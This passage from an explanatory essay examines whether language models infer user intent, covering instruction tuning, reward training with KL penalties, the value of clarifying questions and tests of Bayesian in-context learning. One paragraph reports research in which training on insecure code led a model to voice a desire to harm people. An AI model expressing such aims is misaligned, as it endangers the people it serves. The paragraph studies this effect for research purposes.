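Even if the responses came from the users themselves and the network matched the posterior predictive exactly, this would not show that the network had inferred anyone's intent. The theorem concerns the probabilities of responses, and different sets of intents can lead to the same responses.

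Of 100 people in the original example, 44 type "fix this paragraph". A second, hypothetical group of 100 people has only two intents. Forty want to save time and always get a correction. Sixty want to impress a reader and get whichever edit would impress that reader most. Each cell below lists the number of people who got a correction, a rewrite and a fact check, in that order.

| Group | Intent | After "fix this paragraph" | After any other wording |
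|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Grammar (50) | 30, 0, 0 | 20, 0, 0 |
| Original | Style (40) | 0, 12, 0 | 0, 28, 0 |
| Original | Facts (10) | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 8 |
| **Original** | **Total** | **30, 12, 2** | **20, 28, 8** |
| New | Save time (40) | 22, 0, 0 | 18, 0, 0 |
| New | Impress a reader (60) | 8, 12, 2 | 2, 28, 8 |
| **New** | **Total** | **30, 12, 2** | **20, 28, 8** |

The totals are identical, so the two groups produce the same training data. (The table combines all other wordings into one request to save space, but the same construction works for each wording separately.) After "fix this paragraph", the correct posterior is 0.682, 0.273 and 0.045 in the original group, and one half for each intent in the new group. A network trained on either group would have the same loss and end up with the same weights. These pairs therefore can't determine which set of intents the network represents,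 or whether it represents intents at all.

Defining a user's intent as the kind of response the user wants would make the premise true by definition, and "intent" would then explain nothing beyond the response. The definition fits the original example, where each intent leads to exactly one kind of response, so predicting the response is the same as inferring the intent. But the difference between saving time and impressing a reader would show up later, for instance when the model has to decide whether to offer three alternative versions. Training data that included such follow-ups would make it possible to distinguish these two groups. In general, varied data narrow down the possible intents but never reduce them to a single set.

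To show that a network has a belief about intent, researchers would need evidence beyond the response probabilities. They could look for an internal state that tracks the same intent across different wordings. They could then alter that state and check whether the responses change as they would for a user with a different intent, including on tasks not used to find the state. The state should also shift in the right direction when the user adds a clue, such as a deadline. Later experiments look for such states by probing, which means training small classifiers on a network's internal activity.

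Asking the model what the user wants is a weaker test, because tuning can improve what a model puts into words without improving what it keeps track of. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found this for a different ability, tracking things in a story. Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2 models' scores by up to 52.4 percentage points when they had to answer questions, but it did not help on an implicit version of the task, where one model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

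### What pretraining already teaches

The usual account, repeated in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026), is that training on instruction-response pairs explicitly teaches models to follow instructions. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) had already argued that models learn much of what this requires during pretraining, which teaches them to infer the aims of a text's author.

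Andreas claims that a language model, while predicting the next word, sometimes forms an approximate and partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text. Andreas also claims that this representation then influences what the model generates, much as an author's intentions influence what the author writes.

The reasoning resembles the log-loss argument, with the author's state of mind as the hidden variable. People have beliefs and desires, form intentions to communicate, and write text. A model has only the text, but inferring what kind of person wrote it helps predict the next sentence. If a sentence begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient", predicting the rest well depends on what else someone who believes that would believe.

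Andreas demonstrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and a third believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article is a list of ten statements by one author. Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 articles with no information about who wrote which. A linear classifier could then identify the author's type from the network's internal state partway through an article, with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for authors of one type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time. The case of the two groups of editors lacks this kind of evidence, which includes both a readable state and an intervention on it.

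For real text, Andreas cites earlier work on an LSTM trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. Although the network never saw the star ratings, one of its units came to indicate with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at an extreme value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Sentiment is a small part of what a reviewer intends, and Andreas acknowledges that such experiments show only narrow aspects of intention. He also warns that training without labels often settles on the wrong hidden variables, partly because the data may not identify the right ones, as with the two groups of editors.

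An author's aims also differ somewhat from a user's intent. Pretraining text contains many requests followed by replies, for example on question-and-answer websites. To predict a reply, a model has to predict how the person answering interpreted the question. That person could only guess what the asker meant, so pretraining on such pages has the same weakness as training on labelers' responses.

### Following instructions without training on the pairs

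If pretraining teaches models how responses relate to requests, tuning should work even with the requests removed. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They replaced every instruction in a dataset of 1,030 instruction-response pairs with an empty string and trained the pretrained model Llama-2-7B on the responses alone, which they call *response tuning*. A language model then compared its answers to new instructions with those of a copy trained on the full pairs. The response-tuned model won 43.3% of these comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the untuned model won 2.4% against the same copy.

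Response tuning gives a network no information about which response belongs with which request. In the editing example, the best predictor after an empty string outputs the overall proportions of the responses (0.5, 0.4 and 0.1). A network that ignored the request would have reached the lowest loss. The trained models responded to the request anyway, so they must have learned to do so in pretraining.

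One possible leak is that a response can restate its instruction. Slightly under 10% of the responses did so, and removing these restatements made almost no difference.

Hewitt and colleagues checked whether the untuned model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the response to some other instruction. It did so 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model at 77.4%. The untuned model could therefore already match responses to requests. A likely reason it still answered badly is that it assigned even higher probability to other text, such as a further instruction in the same style.

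The training responses don't even have to be suitable for general instructions. Hewitt and colleagues trained models on a single narrow task, then tested them on general instructions. The win rate was 23.7% after training on maths problems, 22.9% after 571 poems, 16.9% after short Python programs and 14.6% after recipes. A model trained only to write poems could write a biography when asked for one. The exception was the model trained on chess games, with a win rate of 2.1%. It answered almost everything with a chess game, perhaps because nearly all chess games begin in the same few ways.

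Hewitt and colleagues also got a win rate of 24.4% without any training, by adjusting the untuned model's output with three handwritten rules. The rules made the model more likely to stop as its response got longer, discouraged repetition, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 tokens. None of them refers to the content of the request. Win rates like these are still far below the 50% that would indicate equality, and Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the three sample answers they print to be good.

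These results would be less surprising if the pretraining dataset already contained instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the main experiment on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any, and got a win rate of 43.7%. An and colleagues independently found similar results with four newer pretrained models and three datasets. They also added refusals to the training responses without the corresponding unsafe requests. The models learned to refuse unsafe requests at rates approaching those of models trained on both requests and responses, so they must have been able to recognise which requests the refusals fit.

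These results refute the claim that models need the pairs to learn to follow instructions at all, but they are much weaker evidence about ambiguous requests. Hewitt and colleagues' matching test compares the right response with one written for an unrelated instruction. A model can pass by matching a request for tiramisu with a recipe instead of a poem, without having learned how often "fix this paragraph" means correcting the grammar and how often it means improving the style.

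Training on instruction-response pairs does seem to help with finer distinctions. An and colleagues tested models on 500 instructions that break down into separate requirements. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after training on the pairs and 69% after training on responses alone. In one case, a user wanted exam questions followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and used commas.

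### Selecting and sharpening an existing ability

Defenders of instruction tuning can accept all this and say that tuning selects and sharpens an inference that pretraining has already taught. Bayes' rule shows how the work could divide. If each intent leads to one kind of response, the probability of a response given a request is proportional to

P(y) × P(x | y)

Response tuning provides P(y), the overall proportions of the three kinds of response, which are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 here. Pretraining could provide P(x | y), the probability that someone who gets each kind of response would word the request this way, which is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives P(y | x) values of 0.682, 0.273 and 0.045, even though tuning never paired a response with a request. Hewitt and colleagues did not test whether networks combine the two in this way, and the poetry result makes a literal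 version doubtful. If tuning set P(y) to almost nothing but poems, the model would write a biography only if the likelihood overwhelmingly favored one.

A newer paper, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), builds on Andreas and proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training pair is evidence about what sort of character would give that response to that request. A model trained on poems may learn mainly that the Assistant does what people ask, which would explain the biographies.

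Marks and colleagues also describe a case where the request clearly matters. Training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests can make it express, in unrelated conversations, a desire to harm people. Training on the same code does not have this broad effect if the requests explicitly ask for insecure code. The request-response pairs therefore carry information that the responses alone do not, but here that information is about the Assistant's character, which is a different hidden variable from the user's intent.

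*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring intent. The study gave models short conversations, each with two possible replies, and asked what the speaker meant by each reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. For example, a colleague who is asked "Are you going to the gym?" might answer "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Another language model scored the explanations out of ten against references that people had checked. Pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion weights already averaged about 6. After instruction tuning and further training on human preferences, models generally scored 8 or more.

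An earlier study by Ruis and colleagues credited instruction tuning with this ability, because only certain instruction-tuned models clearly beat chance on yes-or-no questions about implied meaning. Yu and colleagues' scores suggest that models have much of this ability before tuning. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B to the pretrained one 73.1% of the time, but it preferred the pretrained version of the 32B model 56.7% of the time. Some of the gains from tuning may also come from better explanations rather than better inference, as the entity-tracking results suggest.

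In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure how much information must be added to a model for it to perform a task. They looked for the shortest program that gets the model to a given score, counting any prompts, training examples or extra weights the program contains. On a test of instructions whose results a program can check, the best score they could get from an untrained version of Olmo3-7B was 26.6%. With the pretrained version, they reached 68.5% using a program of about 3 megabytes. With the fully trained version, making the program longer than about 1 kilobyte had little effect on the score.

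On these figures, pretraining makes good performance possible and later training makes it easy to reach. The developers had included data for this particular test in the later training, which may explain part of the drop. The program sizes are also upper limits, since shorter programs may exist. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises other research consistent with this view of later training, which found that tuning makes models attend more sharply to the words of the instruction and mostly draws out abilities they already have.

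A change that is easy to reach can still make a large practical difference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, argues that models generalize across tasks far more reliably after explicit training on instructions and responses. Critics of the view that tuning is superficial, such as Raghavendra and colleagues, have found that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond the first few training examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this and respond that any claim about how little tuning adds must specify a level of performance.

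A more direct test of where models learn to weigh intents would use ambiguous requests. Researchers could tune two copies of a pretrained model on the same requests and responses, but pair "fix this paragraph" mostly with corrections in one copy and mostly with rewrites in the other. They could then try wordings that neither copy saw in tuning, such as "sort this paragraph out". If the copies responded differently, the different pairings would have taught them something about intent that extends beyond one phrase. If both responded as the pretrained model's probabilities would predict, their interpretation of the new wording would have come from pretraining.

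## Sampling an interpretation, choosing the best answer, or asking

Suppose a network has the right response probabilities for "fix this paragraph": 0.682 for a correction, 0.273 for a rewrite and 0.045 for a fact check. To produce one response, it could draw at random in those proportions, pick the response that would serve users best on average, or ask this user what they want. Training on log loss leads to random draws, and training on rewards leads towards the response that is best on average. Asking helps only later in the conversation, so only training that takes later turns into account encourages a model to ask.

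### What each edit is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each intent but not the value of each response, which depends on how bad a wrong guess would be for the user. Suppose users get a value of 1 from the edit they wanted and less from any other edit. Someone who wanted a rewrite still benefits a little from grammar corrections, while someone who wanted only grammar corrections may dislike new wording. The payoffs in the table are invented.

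| Response | User wants G (0.682) | User wants S (0.273) | User wants F (0.045) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.764 |
| Style rewrite | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.409 |
| Fact correction | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.114 |

Each expected value is the average of the payoffs in its row, weighted by the posterior. For a system that always corrects the grammar, it is 0.682 × 1 + 0.273 × 0.3 + 0.045 × 0 = 0.764 per user. If a system instead samples its response in proportion to the posterior, its expected value is the average of the three expected values, weighted by the same posterior, which is 0.637. This is about a sixth lower because the random draw doesn't depend on what the particular user wants.

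### Imitation acts on a sampled interpretation

In research on decision-making, *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a transformer to predict the best action in a task from a record of earlier interactions with that task. The transformer isn't told which task it is in, so its output amounts to a posterior over which action is best. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) explains that drawing an action from such a network is equivalent to forming a posterior over tasks, sampling one task from it, and taking the best action for that task.

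The same reasoning applies to an instruction-tuned model that has learned from users' own preferred responses, with intents in place of tasks. If a user gets a rewrite, it is because the model sampled the style interpretation, and the user can't tell from the rewrite that this interpretation had a probability of 27%.

This strategy is called Thompson sampling in statistics, and *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) also identifies it as what a network learns from optimal actions. It works well for an agent that faces the same task many times and sees the results, because the agent learns from occasionally trying a less likely option. A person who pastes in one paragraph and leaves doesn't benefit from that exploration.

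Developers can avoid the random draw by having the model output its most probable token at each step, a method known as *greedy decoding*. In the example, this should usually give a grammar correction, which also has the highest expected value. But the most probable response is not always the best one. Suppose the grammar correction and the rewrite, which both leave a wrong date in the paragraph, are each worth −15 instead of 0 to a user who wanted the facts corrected. The expected value of the grammar correction then falls to 0.082, below the fact correction's 0.114. The fact correction is now the best response, even though the intent it serves has a probability of under 5% and the posterior hasn't changed.

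Compromises also show the difference. A light edit could correct the grammar and smooth only the clumsiest sentence. If this edit is worth 0.85 to users who want grammar, 0.7 to those who want style and nothing to those who want facts, its expected value is 0.770, slightly higher than that of any response in the table under the original payoffs. A network that imitated the edits people most wanted would never produce it, because it is nobody's first choice.

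### Reward training as a Bayesian update

Reinforcement learning can find such a compromise because it scores whatever the model generates and makes high-scoring responses more probable. The reward model receives the request and the response but not the intent, so at best its scores are the expected values in the table. They can be less accurate, because the reward model learns the raters' assumptions about intent, just as a network trained on labelers' demonstrations learns how labelers guess. If every rater assumes that users want grammar, the scores become 1, 0.2 and 0.1.

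A model that maximized reward alone would put all its probability on the top-scoring response. The theory paper *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the diversity of outputs keeps declining in such training. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, typically the instruction-tuned model that they started from. For a given request, training then tries to maximize

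expected reward under π − β × KL( π ‖ reference )

where π is the new model's distribution over responses and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π has a simple form:

π\*(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp[ r(x, y) ÷ β ] ÷ Z(x)

Here r(x, y) is the reward, and dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerators over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum is the reference model reweighted towards responses with high rewards.

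To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(x, y) = β log[ π\*(y | x) ÷ reference(y | x) ] + β log Z(x). Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β × KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first term doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, that is, when π equals π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses this equivalence to argue for the view in its title.

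In the editing example, take the exact posterior predictive as the reference and the expected values as rewards.

| Penalty strength | Correction | Rewrite | Fact check | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.682 | 0.273 | 0.045 | 0.637 |
| β = 1 | 0.760 | 0.213 | 0.026 | 0.671 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.908 | 0.088 | 0.004 | 0.730 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.988 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.760 |

A large β keeps the model close to imitation, while a small β makes it almost always choose the best response. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* describes the same trade-off, in which the penalty preserves some diversity if the reference model is reasonably capable but lowers training accuracy.

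The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r ÷ β) in place of the likelihood. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) builds a general scheme on this resemblance, in which each training method defines a target distribution over outputs and then fits a network to it. In-context learning targets the posterior predictive given the examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on demonstrations targets the distribution of the demonstrators' responses, and reward training with a KL penalty targets π\*, which Fan calls a *Gibbs posterior*. Ordinary fine-tuning can also target π\* if the developer samples responses from the reference model and weights each one's log loss by exp(r ÷ β).

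Fan limits the claim to the targets and the general form of the updates, because the experiments show that two methods can share a target without being interchangeable in practice. Two reinforcement learning algorithms changed a small model's weights in almost exactly the same direction when the training responses stayed close to the reference model. When they didn't, the agreement fell to between 0.11 and 0.36, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. Reward-weighted fine-tuning moved the weights in a clearly different direction even when the responses stayed close, with an agreement of 0.1 to 0.2.

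In Fan's account of reward training, "posterior" means a distribution over responses, not over intents. At β = 0.25, the probability of a grammar correction rises from 0.682 to 0.908 without any new information about users, 27% of whom still want a rewrite. The factor exp(r ÷ β) comes from a reward and a penalty that the developer chose, and is not the probability of any observation.

After such training, the spread of a model's responses no longer reliably indicates the spread of users' intents. Someone who sampled 100 responses and counted 91 corrections would overestimate how many users want a correction. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) cites similar evidence from factual questions, where pretrained models' probabilities tend to match how often their answers are right, and training on human preferences destroys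 this match.

### What a question is worth

If the model asks which edit the user wants and gets a clear answer, it can always deliver an edit worth 1. Without asking, the best it can do is 0.764. The question is therefore worth 0.236, and the model should ask if the user's trouble in reading and answering it is less than that.

Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the general formula for this *value of information*. For a question a, asked after a conversation h, it is

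V(a | h) = average over answers o of [ max over y of E( U(y) | h, a, o ) ] − max over y of E( U(y) | h )

U(y) is the value of response y to the user, and E is the expected value over whatever remains uncertain. The first term is the value of the best response after the user answers, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the value of the best response now.

We can use the formula to compare questions that reveal only part of the intent. Suppose the model asks, "Do you want me to change the style?" With probability 0.273 the user says yes, and a rewrite is worth 1. If the user says no, the probability of the grammar intent and the expected value of a correction both rise to 0.9375. The average is 0.955, which is 0.191 more than the model would expect without asking. That gain is most of the value of learning the intent exactly. Asking "Should I check the facts?" adds only 0.045.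 A question has no value if the model would make the same edit whatever the answer, even if the answer reveals a lot about the user.

A popular alternative scores questions by *information gain*, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the intent. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model this way, rewarding each question by how much the answer raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. Across five agents, asking these questions raised the average success rate on simulated customer-service tasks by 3.7%. But information gain ignores whether the user's answer would change the model's response. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions. The paper's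 system, REVOIR, has a language model propose possible intents, weigh them, and simulate the user's reply to each candidate question. It asks only if asking has a higher expected value than answering, after a penalty for asking. With one OpenAI model, methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

The value of a question also depends on the stakes. When the penalty for leaving in a wrong date is 15, the best response without asking is worth 0.114, so a question that reveals the intent is worth 0.886 instead of 0.236. The posterior is the same in both cases, so a rule such as "ask if you are less than 80% sure" would lead to the same decision in both.

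Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Value of Information* with a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, choosing questions by their value scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Across four domains and several penalty levels, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

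Asking loses much of its advantage if users can easily correct a wrong guess. Suppose the model fixes the grammar straight away, and the 31.8% of users who wanted something else say so and then get the right edit. If having to correct the model lowers the value of the result by k, acting first is worth 1 − 0.318k on average. If answering a question lowers it by c, asking first is worth 1 − c, because every user has to answer. Asking is therefore better only if c is less than about a third of k. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections after an answer, REVOIR was the only method they tested that needed fewer questions and corrections in total than before.

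This calculation assumes that the user notices and explains the mistake, and that the model then recovers fully. The users in that experiment were simulated by language models, and real people explain less. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people withheld facts that an AI planner needed, then replied to its plans. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. Corrections from real people may therefore take several turns, which strengthens the case for asking first.

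### Why training on single exchanges discourages questions

A clarifying question is a poor response if the conversation stops there. A rater who sees only "Do you want grammar or style?" may score it near zero because it contains no edited paragraph. The question's benefit comes two messages later, after the user has answered and the model has made the right edit.

The formula for π\* shows how much this matters. Suppose that β = 0.25 and that the reference model asks which edit the user wants in 10% of its responses and otherwise responds in the usual proportions. If the rater stops reading at the question and gives it a reward of 0, the optimal policy after training asks 0.7% of the time. If the rater reads on to the final edit and subtracts 0.1 for the user's trouble, the question earns 0.9 and the optimal policy asks 20% of the time.

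Imitation training doesn't supply the missing incentive to ask, because log loss teaches a model to ask as often as the people who wrote its training responses did. If they always guessed, or skipped unclear requests as OpenAI's labelers did for InstructGPT, the model that best predicts their responses will almost never ask, even if it has the exact posterior over intents.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that models rarely asked for clarification because each message was judged on its own, and proposed judging messages by the later outcome. Their training used short factual questions to which different people had given different answers. For each candidate clarifying question, several simulated users replied, each with a different one of these answers in mind. The model then gave each user a final answer, and the candidate earned credit for each user who got the expected answer.

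Each model received a score from 0 to 100 for how well its answers matched the full set that people expected. A version of Llama 3 that answered directly scored 24.8, and sampling several answers didn't help (24.7). A version that always asked first scored 31.5. Its score was 30.9 after further training with a reward model built from single-message preferences, and 36.5 after training with a reward based on later outcomes instead. With two other models, the single-message reward helped a little, but less than the outcome-based one.

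Deciding when to ask a clarifying question was harder than deciding which one to ask. When Zhang and colleagues let a version of Llama 2 choose between asking and answering, its choices matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choices. It did better at recognizing when its direct answer would be correct (61.9% against 55.4%), which matters more for deciding whether asking is worthwhile.

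Extra reasoning doesn't seem to fix the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they used the extra effort to compose a better answer.

Newer models do ask, but not very selectively. Tang and colleagues gave four 2026 models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, with some facts known only to a simulated user. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others had the same form but made no difference, like the return time of a van that would be back early anyway. The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the ones that didn't. On the largest tasks, this difference disappeared. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average loss of 0.03 when it received all the facts at the start and 0.60 when it had to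 ask for them, where 0 is the best possible plan and 1 is a plan that can't work. The models had a clear incentive to ask, because they were told that their first plan would count.

### Training a model on what its questions recover

Rewarding a model for the outcome of a conversation requires knowing what the user wanted. Pranav and colleagues meet this requirement by starting with the complete intent and removing parts of it. They had a language model split each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions into at least 20 separate details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the caution sign weathered?" They then hid between 1 and 15 details, favouring important ones, and had a model rewrite the rest as a natural request. One request included a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign but left out the black horse and buggy on it.

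The assistant, an 8-billion-weight model named Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who could see the full description but was told to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description of the picture, and the reward was the share of hidden details that this description contained. Training compared 32 attempts at the same request and made the above-average ones more probable. It used no KL penalty, so the formula for π\* doesn't apply here.

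In theory, a model can learn the value of each question from a single reward at the end of the conversation. A question's value is how much its answer is expected to improve the best result the model can achieve. Added up over a conversation, these improvements equal the final result minus the best result the model could have achieved from the request alone. The choice of questions doesn't affect that baseline, so maximizing the final reward also maximizes the questions' total value, provided that the model uses the answers well.

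In tests with a simulated user who answered every question, the share of hidden details recovered rose from 27.7% before training to 78.2% after. When the model asked no questions, the share was 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the model had learned to ask better questions rather than make better guesses. Some of its success came from broad questions. In an audit, 31% of the simulated user's answers revealed two or more hidden details.

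Pranav and colleagues then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people completed six sessions each, for a total of 456. In each session, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image that would match it, and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping whenever they liked. Half the sessions used the trained model and half used the original.

| Average per session | Original model | Trained model |
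|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time (seconds) | 534 | 440 |
| Words in the dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Tokens generated by the model | 5,563 | 2,698 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The gain compares the final image with one generated from the participant's first request, using a numerical measure of similarity. The gain nearly doubled, although participants answered about two fewer questions. They read and wrote more, because the trained model's questions were longer and drew longer answers. Some of the time saved may have been less waiting, since the trained model generated half as many tokens. Pranav and colleagues didn't show that participants were happier with the images or found the task less tiring.

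The study also doesn't show that the model had learned when to stop. Both versions kept asking questions until the participant ended them, so the drop from 4.90 to 2.81 reflects participants' decisions. In training, the number of questions always equalled the number of hidden details, and the reward included no penalty for the user's effort. In simulations where the trained model could decide when to stop, it usually stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

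Participants also had an unusually clear intent because they could look at the target photograph when answering questions. Someone who types "fix this paragraph" may not know whether they want a rewrite until they see one. The user and the model could then learn more from a draft than from a question.

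## Whether in-context learning is Bayesian

A clarifying question or a first draft helps only if the model uses the reply well. *In-context learning* is when a language model adapts to a task using examples or descriptions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Since 2021, researchers have argued about whether it is a form of Bayesian inference. Most of the evidence comes from coins, dice and invented documents, for which researchers can calculate the exact posterior and compare it with a model's predictions.

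An instruction and an example are both evidence about a hidden task, and Bayes' rule applies to both in the same way. Suppose someone types "fix this paragraph" and also pastes in two versions of a sentence, from before and after an earlier edit that changed its style. Suppose such an example would be included by 10% of people who want grammar corrected, 80% of those who want a rewrite, and 10% of those who want the facts corrected. Multiplying these by the earlier products (0.30, 0.12 and 0.02) gives 0.030, 0.096 and 0.002, which add up to 0.128. The posterior probability of grammar correction falls from 0.682 to 0.234, that of a rewrite rises from 0.273 to 0.750, and that of fact correction falls from 0.045 to 0.016, so one example makes a rewrite the most likely intent.

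### Inferring a document's hidden concept

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked why a model trained only to continue text can pick up a task from a few examples. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish".

Their explanation relies on the coherence of real documents. In their model of pretraining text, each document has a hidden concept, drawn at random, such as the format of a short biography. The concept fixes the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each one. Since the concept stays the same throughout the document, a network has to infer it from the earlier tokens to predict the later ones well. The best prediction is again a posterior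 predictive, with concepts in place of intents.

But a prompt full of examples doesn't look like a pretraining document. In a biography, an occupation might follow "German", but "Mahatma Gandhi" almost never would. So every concept, including the right one, gives the prompt a low probability. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept can still outweigh the others as examples accumulate. This happens if, for every wrong concept, the evidence an average example provides against it is larger than the distortion that the unnatural joins between examples could cause. The evidence grows with the length of an example, while the distortion has a fixed limit.

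For instance, if each example favours the right concept by 0.5 nats on average and the joins between examples cancel at most 0.3 of that, a wrong concept loses at least 0.2 nats per example. After 20 examples, its probability relative to the right concept has fallen by a factor of at least e⁴, or about 55.

The theorem assumes that the network has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept occurs in it. It guarantees only that the most probable answer is correct in the limit of many examples. A network could meet that guarantee and still give badly wrong probabilities after one short request, which is usually all it gets when a user writes "fix this paragraph".

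To test the idea, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens, drawn from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs trained on it learned from examples in their prompts, and did better with more and longer examples. In one setting, an LSTM answered 95.8% of prompts correctly and a 12-layer transformer 81.2%, although the LSTM's loss on held-out documents was slightly higher (1.35 against 1.33). Loss on the training distribution is therefore not enough to predict how well a network handles prompts that look different from the training documents.

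The researchers then removed parts of the setup. In-context learning failed when all the pretraining documents came from one concept, which left no concept to infer. It also failed when the documents contained every possible transition between tokens but in random patterns, so variety alone was not enough. Finally, it failed on prompts based on concepts absent from pretraining.

One result fits the Bayesian account less well. Xie and colleagues tested the same four examples in all 24 possible orders, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40% between orders. If the examples are independent, their order carries no information about the task, so it should not affect a Bayesian learner's predictions.

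### The martingale test

The main case against the Bayesian account builds on this point about order. Take the coin of unknown bias from earlier, for which the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6 after two heads in three tosses. Now imagine the next toss instead of making it. With probability 0.6 it lands heads, and the prediction for the toss after it rises to 4 ÷ 6 = 0.667. With probability 0.4 it lands tails, and the prediction falls to 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. The average is

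0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6

which is the same as before. The *martingale property* is the requirement that, given the same observed data, the prediction for the next toss equals the prediction for any later toss. Imagined data then make no difference on average. A model that moved to 0.75 after an imagined head and 0.5 after an imagined tail would average 0.65, and would have become more confident of heads without seeing anything new. Any Bayesian learner that treats the order of the data as irrelevant must have the martingale property.

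Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this on models including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several versions of GPT. They put observed values in the prompt, had the model generate many continuations, and checked whether later generated values differed systematically from earlier ones. They ran the same procedure on a reference Bayesian model to estimate how much variation to expect by chance.

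| Data | Values observed | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of heads | 50 | 25 | Most models passed; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| The same coins | 50 | 100 | More frequent failures |
| Numbers from a bell curve with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Patients with or without a symptom and a disease, described in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

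If in-context learning is Bayesian, a model's uncertainty should also shrink at the Bayesian rate as it observes more coin tosses. In tests, uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their results do refute the claim that it is exactly Bayesian for data whose order is irrelevant. The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence against approximate Bayesian inference because, as Falck and colleagues note, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. But the bell-curve and patient experiments used fairly short continuations, so accumulated error is a less convincing explanation there.

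A defender could also reply that the models have a different prior. Order matters in much real text, and a Bayesian learner that expected the coin's bias to change would fail the test too. This reply is correct, but it makes the Bayesian account untestable unless the prior is fixed in advance. Any model that predicts one token at a time defines a probability for every sequence, so some prior over sequences will always reproduce its behaviour exactly.

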